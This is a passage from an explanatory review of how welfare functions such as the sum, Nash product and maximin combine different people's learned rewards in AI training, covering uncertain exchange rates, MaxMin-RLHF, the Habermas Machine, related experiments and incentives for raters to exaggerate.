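Sen's approach keeps the sum without assuming that anyone knows the exact exchange rate. Suppose one of user 2's units is worth k of user 1's. The sums are then 10 + k for P, 6 + 4k for Q and 4.5 + 4.5k for R. As before, P has the highest sum when k is below 4/3, Q when k is between 4/3 and 3, and R when k is above 3. P also beats R whenever k is below 11/7, or about 1.57. The evaluator chooses a plausible range for k and reports only the comparisons that hold throughout that range.

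| Plausible range of k | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | P is better than Q, and Q is better than R |
| 0.5 to 2 | Q is better than R |
| 1.4 to 2.8 | Q is better than both P and R |
| 0.25 to 4 | Nothing |

Limiting k to between 0.5 and 2 is enough to rule out R. The choice between P and Q then depends on whether k is above 4/3, and the evaluator can publish that threshold for readers to judge. If k could be any positive number, the only rankings left would be those everyone agrees on.

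If the evaluator is confident that k is between 4/3 and 3, the choice of score matters less, because Q has the highest sum throughout that range. Q also has the highest product when measured from a baseline of 0. If the users' zeros mean the same thing, Q has the highest minimum of any single response too.

Averaging over the possible rates gives a ranking that depends on whose unit stays fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1/4 or 4. A unit of user 2's reward is then worth 2.125 of user 1's units on average, so Q ranks higher if user 1's unit is fixed. But a unit of user 1's reward is also worth 2.125 of user 2's units on average, so P ranks higher if user 2's unit is fixed. Averaging therefore still requires a common unit, whereas the range from 1/4 to 4 is the same whichever user's unit is fixed.

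### Where a range could come from

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, suggests that comparisons should be more precise between people who are more alike. In one of his models, everyone's utility has the same zero, such as permanent unconsciousness, but the units differ. If d is the psychological distance between two people and c is a constant above 1, then

$$c^{-d}\le k\le c^{d}$$

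With c = 2, users who are one unit apart have a k between 1/2 and 2, so an evaluator can rule out R. If they are two units apart, k could be anywhere from 1/4 to 4, and the evaluator can rank nothing.

Pivato uses the model to compare levels of well-being, which matters for the maximin score. User 2 is worse off than user 1 under P unless k is at least 10. In another of his models, people's rewards share a unit but may have different zeros. User 2 is then worse off under P unless the zeros differ by at least 9. Under R, both rewards are 4.5, so even a tiny difference between the zeros could decide who is worse off.

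Pivato argues that people can make some comparisons of this kind because they already make them about their own lives. Someone who remembers enjoying the piano less as a teenager is comparing two rather different minds, and so is someone deciding whether to have therapy. These examples support comparisons between similar people, but they don't provide a value for c or a way to measure psychological distance. For learned rewards, the range must also allow for differences in consistency. In the tilted-bars experiment described earlier, consistency differed by up to a factor of six, and a range of 1/6 to 6 would leave P, Q and R unranked.

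Pivato also describes using several imperfect measures of well-being, or a jury whose members each make their own comparisons, and accepting only unanimous results, because majority decisions can form cycles. An evaluator could treat common normalisation rules as such a jury. The four rules compared earlier gave rates from 1 to 1.57. All four rank Q above R, and none ranks R above P, so R is ruled out. But with the terrible response S on the list, the three normalisation rules give rates between about 7 and 12 and all favour R, so the reliability of a unanimous result depends on which responses are listed.

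Pivato explains that respecting people's own tastes conflicts with the rule that anyone who scores higher on every objective measure is better off. Suppose Ana cares more about accuracy and Ben more about brevity, and Ben's answer scores 1 for accuracy and 2 for brevity. By the rule, Ana would be better off than Ben if her answer scored 1.01 and 2.01. She would prefer an answer that scored 2 and 1, so that would make her better off still. By the rule again, Ben would be better off than Ana if his answer then scored 2.01 and 1.01. Yet Ben prefers his original 1 and 2, so the rule implies that he is better off than himself.

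Whether research could narrow the range depends on why the range exists. Pivato distinguishes cases where we don't know the true comparison from cases where none exists. He compares the second case to relativity, in which neither of two distant events need have happened first. If he is right about the second case, better data could still remove errors in the learned rewards, but some responses would stay unranked.

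### Larger groups

With many people, each person's reward has its own uncertain multiplier. Suppose each multiplier can be anywhere from 1/c to c. System X is certain to beat system Y only if it would still win when everyone who prefers X has the smallest multiplier and everyone who prefers Y has the largest. If G is the total gain in learned reward from choosing X, and L is the total loss, this requires

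$$\frac{G}{c}>cL,\quad\text{or}\quad G>c^2L$$

The gains must be more than 2.25 times the losses if c = 1.5, and more than four times the losses if c = 2.

Large groups with mixed preferences rarely meet this condition. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would gain one unit from X and 40 per cent would lose one. Two people chosen at random prefer the same system 52 per cent of the time, and that system then ranks higher for the pair. With c = 1.5, X ranks higher for a random group of 100 only if at least 70 of them gain, which happens 2 to 3 per cent of the time. Across the whole population, the gains are only 1.5 times the losses, which is not enough to rank the systems.

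This test is often too cautious because it is based on the worst case, in which everyone on one side cares less than their rewards suggest and everyone on the other side cares more. If people's scales are unrelated to which system they prefer, most of the errors cancel out. Suppose 600 people prefer X and 400 prefer Y, each by one unit, and each person's multiplier is independently ½ or 2 with equal probability. In the worst case Y would lead by 500 units, but on average X leads by 250, with a standard deviation of about 24, so X almost certainly wins.

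The errors do not cancel if people's scales are related to their preferences. For example, people who prefer Y might mostly be reading in a second language, which would make their learned rewards too small. The evaluator can report how large the difference in scales must be to change the result. Here, X wins unless a unit of learned reward counts for at least 1.5 times as much, on average, among people who prefer Y as among those who prefer X.

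## What happened when systems were trained or ranked by these scores?

Researchers have used welfare scores to choose statements for divided groups, to train language models and to decide whose feedback to collect. Most assumed that rewards could be compared between people, so their experiments support keeping people's preferences separate more strongly than they support any particular score.

### Statements for divided groups

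In 2022, Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in Britain to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The participants worked in groups of four or five. For each question, the system chose the candidate statement with the highest predicted welfare, and the group's members rated it from 1 to 7.

The predictions came from one reward model, which took the question, a single member's opinion and a candidate statement as input. To train it, Bakker and colleagues turned people's ratings into pairs of statements and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less. Each remaining pair recorded only which statement the person preferred, so a gap of two points counted the same as a gap of six. The researchers assumed, for simplicity, that the predicted rewards were comparable between people, so an error in one member's scale could change which statement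 won.

Groups preferred the utilitarian version's statements more than 70 per cent of the time over those of language models given only instructions or examples. In 41 per cent of the rounds where members had started on different sides, at least one of its statements won everyone's agreement. When the system left out a member's opinion, that member's agreement was about half a point lower on average, so the statements reflected the particular group's opinions.

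But the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues used the utilitarian, Nash and maximin scores to produce statements, then calculated all three scores from people's actual ratings. None of the three kinds of statement had the expected advantage on the score used to produce it. The only difference too large to put down to chance was that the utilitarian statements did better than the maximin ones on the maximin score.

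They suggest that the utilitarian statements already pleased dissenters, so the other scores could improve little on them. This is plausible, because about half the questions did not divide the group, and a statement that suits everybody wins under any score. Prediction errors may also have contributed, since the lowest predicted reward tends to belong to the member whose reward the model has most underestimated. The experiment therefore does not show how much the choice of score matters for a deeply divided group.

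Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) avoided comparing rewards between people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their system, the Habermas Machine, also drafts statements and predicts how much each person will agree with them. It then converts each person's predicted rewards into a ranking and combines the rankings by a voting rule such as the Schulze method, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains. The Schulze method compares every pair of statements by majority. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares the strongest chains of victories leading from one statement to another. People then criticise the winning statement, and the system chooses a revised one in the same way, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).

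Multiplying one person's predicted rewards by ten doesn't change their ranking of the statements, so it can't give them more influence. But a predicted lead of 0.01 also counts as much as a lead of 5, so three people who barely prefer one statement can outvote two who strongly object to it.

According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases. They judged the machine's statements better at presenting the majority's position, but found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority's position. This is reassuring about using the machine in place of a mediator, but it doesn't show whether the minority would have done better if the machine had combined rewards instead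 of rankings. A later system, *Habermolt* (2026), lets an AI representative of each person propose and rank statements, but it still picks the winner by the Schulze method.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the maximin score to training. They began with a theorem about the usual method, which fits one reward to everybody's choices. For each group, they compared the resulting policy with one trained for that group alone, and judged both by the group's own reward. They proved that the group's loss is at least

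$$K\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and K depends on the training settings and the features of the responses. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

The paper calls this an impossibility result, but no shared policy could meet its standard when groups want different things. A maximin policy fails it too, because it gives each group less than a system of its own would. The theorem is a good reason to record who disagrees with whom, but it does not show that developers should maximise the minimum.

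The method assumes that nobody knows which group each user belongs to. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to its assigned users and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In tests with two groups, this sorted every user correctly after four rounds. During training, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

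Finding the worst-off group requires comparing levels of reward between groups, which the users' choices do not determine. The algorithm compares the average outputs of the groups' reward models without first putting them on a common scale, so a group whose model happened to score every response 5 points higher might never count as the worst off.

In a small test, 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a clear improvement, but it was easy to achieve because the two preferences don't conflict.

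In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to play the users. GPT-4 also judged how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. The table shows averages over the three pairs of groups tested.

| Training method | Wins for group A | Wins for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, separate rewards | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward, equal numbers of users | 55.2% | 52.9% |
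| One reward, ten A users for each B user | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The maximin method raised the minority's win rate by about 12 points over the single reward trained on unequal groups, without making the majority worse off. The single reward did so badly partly because, in one of the three datasets, it predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

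However, the maximin method learned its rewards from equal numbers of users in each group, so the second row is a fairer comparison. In that row, group B gains only about 4 points. Each win rate is based on 50 instructions, so chance could account for a difference of that size. The maximin method also makes two changes at once, keeping the groups' rewards separate and combining them by taking the minimum. Adding up the same two rewards might have helped group B just as much.

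### What a guarantee can cover

Zhong and colleagues use data that record which party made each choice, so they do not have to discover the groups. They treat each party's reward as a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They also assume that the parties' weights are combinations of a few shared patterns, so one party's choices help estimate another's reward.

Their method is deliberately cautious. For each party, it keeps every set of weights that fits the choices reasonably well, not just the best estimate. It scores each policy under the least favourable of these weights and chooses the policy with the highest score. A response that looks good only because few people have compared it therefore gains little.

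Suppose there are M parties with n comparisons each, d features and r shared patterns. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the welfare lost through estimation error is at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

C* is large if the data contain little information about the responses the best policy would give. Quadrupling the comparisons from each party would halve the bound. Adding parties shrinks the term that contains d, because each party's data help reveal the shared patterns. The same bound applies to the sum, the minimum and the product.

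This bound measures the loss in rewards whose scales the model has already fixed by giving every party a consistency parameter of 1, so it does not supply the comparison between people that the sum and the minimum need. Using the same parameter for everyone makes parties that choose less consistently seem to care less, and more data would not correct this.

The model's features also help set the zero point of each party's reward scale. If developers measured every feature relative to the average response to the same prompt, the model would predict the same choices, but each party's average reward would shift by its own constant. The policy with the highest sum of rewards would stay the same, but the one with the highest minimum or product could change. Zhong and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the normalisation. They also mention the alternative of measuring each party's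 gains from its own baseline, which would remove the constants.

The method was tested on 24 simulated parties with three types of preference, using three prompts and nine possible responses to each. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The cautious method lost less Nash welfare than either pooling the data or estimating each party's reward independently. Pooling still lost a substantial amount with 3,000 comparisons per party, even when every party had equal weight. The policy trained for the Nash score also did better than the pooled policy on the utilitarian score (the sum) and the maximin score (the minimum). These results support learning separate rewards, but the simulation used the same scale to generate the choices and to judge the policies, so it could not reveal an error in comparing rewards between people.

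### Combining qualities instead of people

Changing the score usually means training the model again. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, reduce the training needed to use any score in the family from the sum to the minimum. They first train a specialist model for each reward. They can then calculate the best policy for any weighted sum of the rewards by mixing the specialists' probabilities, without further training.

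To handle the other scores, the method sets a target and repeatedly adjusts the weights. Suppose the current rewards are 6 and 4, and the target is a minimum of 5. The nearest point that meets the target is (6, 5), so the next step puts all its weight on the second reward. If both rewards fall short, both get some weight. The practical version averages these weights over seven rounds.

The experiments combined harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, using reward models that other developers had trained. They therefore tested how to balance qualities of an answer rather than different people's welfare. With the parameter set halfway between its values for the sum and the Nash score, the method came closer to its target than three alternatives in nine of ten tests.

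The results for the minimum reward were mixed. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the new method's lower reward was 0.03, compared with −0.14 for MaxMin-RLHF. On harmlessness and humour, the new method scored 1.10 and 1.30, while MaxMin-RLHF scored 1.53 and 1.15, a slightly higher minimum. If the harmlessness model's outputs were 5 per cent larger, the new method would have had the higher minimum with the same answers. There is no obvious sense in which one point of harmlessness equals one point of humour.

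Xiong and Singh also allow groups to give the qualities different weights. They assume all groups share one reward for each quality and each group's weights add up to one. This removes any difference in how strongly groups care overall. In their tests, the two "groups" were two rules for combining the same pair of rewards. In seven of ten cases, their method came closer to satisfying both than a version of MaxMin-RLHF did.

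### Deciding whose feedback to collect

*Who Should We Listen to More?* uses a welfare function before training begins. A developer has a fixed budget for asking people which of two responses they prefer, and a language model guesses the remaining answers. The guesses are worse for some people than for others, so the developer must decide which people's guesses to replace with real answers.

Here a person's "utility" is the accuracy of the labels that represent them, measured as 1 minus the average squared error. This puts everyone on a common scale from 0 to 1 without comparing their feelings. It also gives someone who barely cares which response they get the same claim to accurate labels as someone who cares a great deal.

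At each step, the method chooses the question with the largest estimated gain in welfare. If U is the person's current accuracy and w is a weight set by the developer, the gain is roughly proportional to

$$\text{expected reduction in error}\times w\times(U+0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

When ρ is 1, improvements count equally whatever a person's current accuracy, and lower values give more weight to improvements for people whose labels are less accurate. The weight w can also favour a group that is especially important to the application.

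The researchers tested this on invented people with written profiles and synthetic preferences. With real labels for 20 per cent of the questions, average accuracy was about 90 per cent, roughly 3 points higher than with the best competing method. Doubling a chosen group's weight and setting ρ to −5 raised that group's accuracy by about 4 points and lowered the overall average by at most 0.2 points.

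Favouring people with inaccurate labels had much less effect. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the average accuracy of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. One reason may be that the formula favours them only slightly. Before any questions were asked, that tenth had an accuracy of about 77 per cent, compared with an average of 82. Even at ρ = −5, an improvement for someone at 77 per cent counts only 26 per cent more than the same improvement at 82. Without the 0.5 added in the formula, it would count 46 per cent more.

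Models trained with 20 per cent real labels achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement that a complete set would have brought. The differences between welfare settings almost vanished after training. On the two collections where the researchers tried four settings, no measure of the trained model's accuracy for people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points. Choosing questions with this method instead of at random improved accuracy by at least 0.37 points. How well the method predicted the language model's errors therefore mattered more than the welfare function used to combine people's accuracies.

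### Tests with known payoffs

Some benchmarks give everyone's payoffs in advance, so nobody has to learn rewards. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in strategic games, the welfare functions largely agreed. In *AgenticPay* (2026), where models negotiate purchases, the utilitarian, maximin and Nash scores all put the same model first.

The three scores unsurprisingly agree when one outcome is good for everyone. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Mutual cooperation has the highest sum, product and minimum, so a model that cooperates more often tends to do better on all three scores.

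Negotiations can have a similar structure. If a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $60, any deal between those prices creates a total gain of $40. Both sides' gains are measured in money, relative to having no deal, so both are zero if the negotiation fails. A model that closes more deals can therefore lead on every score, even though the price also affects the minimum and the product.

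Learned rewards have neither of these by default. Suppose an evaluator estimated the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and made player 2's ten times too large. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 3 and 30, while player 2's exploitation of player 1 would be worth 0 and 50. The sum would favour exploitation, by 50 to 33, though the product and the minimum would still favour cooperation. In the warehouse experiment described earlier, where each person's penalties had an arbitrary scale, the choice of rule greatly affected who was neglected. The rules' agreement on known payoffs is therefore little reason to expect them to agree on learned rewards.

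### People who exaggerate

These experiments also assume that people answer honestly, but summing unnormalised rewards gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ana prefers response x and picks it 73 per cent of the time, which gives a learned reward gap of 1. Ben prefers y and would honestly pick it 62 per cent of the time, a gap of about 0.5, so x has the higher sum. If Ben instead picks y in all 50 of his comparisons, the regularised estimate described earlier gives him a gap of 4.6, and y wins. Ben can exaggerate in this way even though his choices are binary and each one truthfully names the response he prefers.

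Ben can also gain by exaggerating when options are ranked by their minimum reward. If the reward model centres each person's rewards on zero, Ben's honest rewards are −0.25 for x and 0.25 for y, while Ana's are 0.5 and −0.5, so x has the higher minimum. After Ben exaggerates, his reward for x falls to −2.3. Option x then appears to serve him badly, and y wins because its minimum is still Ana's −0.5.

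The Nash score multiplies people's gains from a baseline, so no one can increase their influence by exaggerating all their gains in the same proportion. People can still benefit by lying about the relative sizes of their gains. In the example with rewards of (10, 1) for P, (6, 4) for Q and (4.5, 4.5) for R, the Nash score selects Q. If user 1 claims that Q and R are each worth only 1, the products become 10 for P, 4 for Q and 4.5 for R. The system then chooses P, and user 1 gets 10 instead of 6.

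Rankings do not solve the problem either. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible winners and voters may rank them in any order, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking, unless the voting rule uses chance or always lets the same voter decide the winner.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume honest feedback. They cite *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025), which shows that pluralistic training methods, including the cautious one described above, can give people a reason to misreport. The paper also analyses the trade-off between truthful answers and high welfare.

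A method that gives users no reason to lie can still produce a low total benefit. Suppose a system picks one of ten users at random and gives everyone that user's favourite response. Nobody can gain by lying about their favourite, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate how much they care, because the method ignores it. But if Ana would gain 1 from x, the other nine would each gain 0.01 from y, and nobody would gain anything from their less preferred response, the best total is 1. This method averages only 0.18 because it chooses y nine times out of ten.

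Payments can give people a reason to report honestly while still taking into account how much they care. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback*, Park and colleagues (2024) ask people for probabilities instead of single choices, and design payments that make it in each person's interest to report truthfully and make the combined result maximise a welfare function. Such payments usually charge people for the loss their reports cause others. If Ana would pay $10 to get x instead of y and Ben would pay $2 to get y instead of x, then x wins and Ana pays $2. Ben could make y win by claiming it is worth $12 to him, but he would then have to pay $10 for something he values at $2.

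Ben therefore has no reason to exaggerate what he would pay, although honest amounts still depend on how rich each person is.
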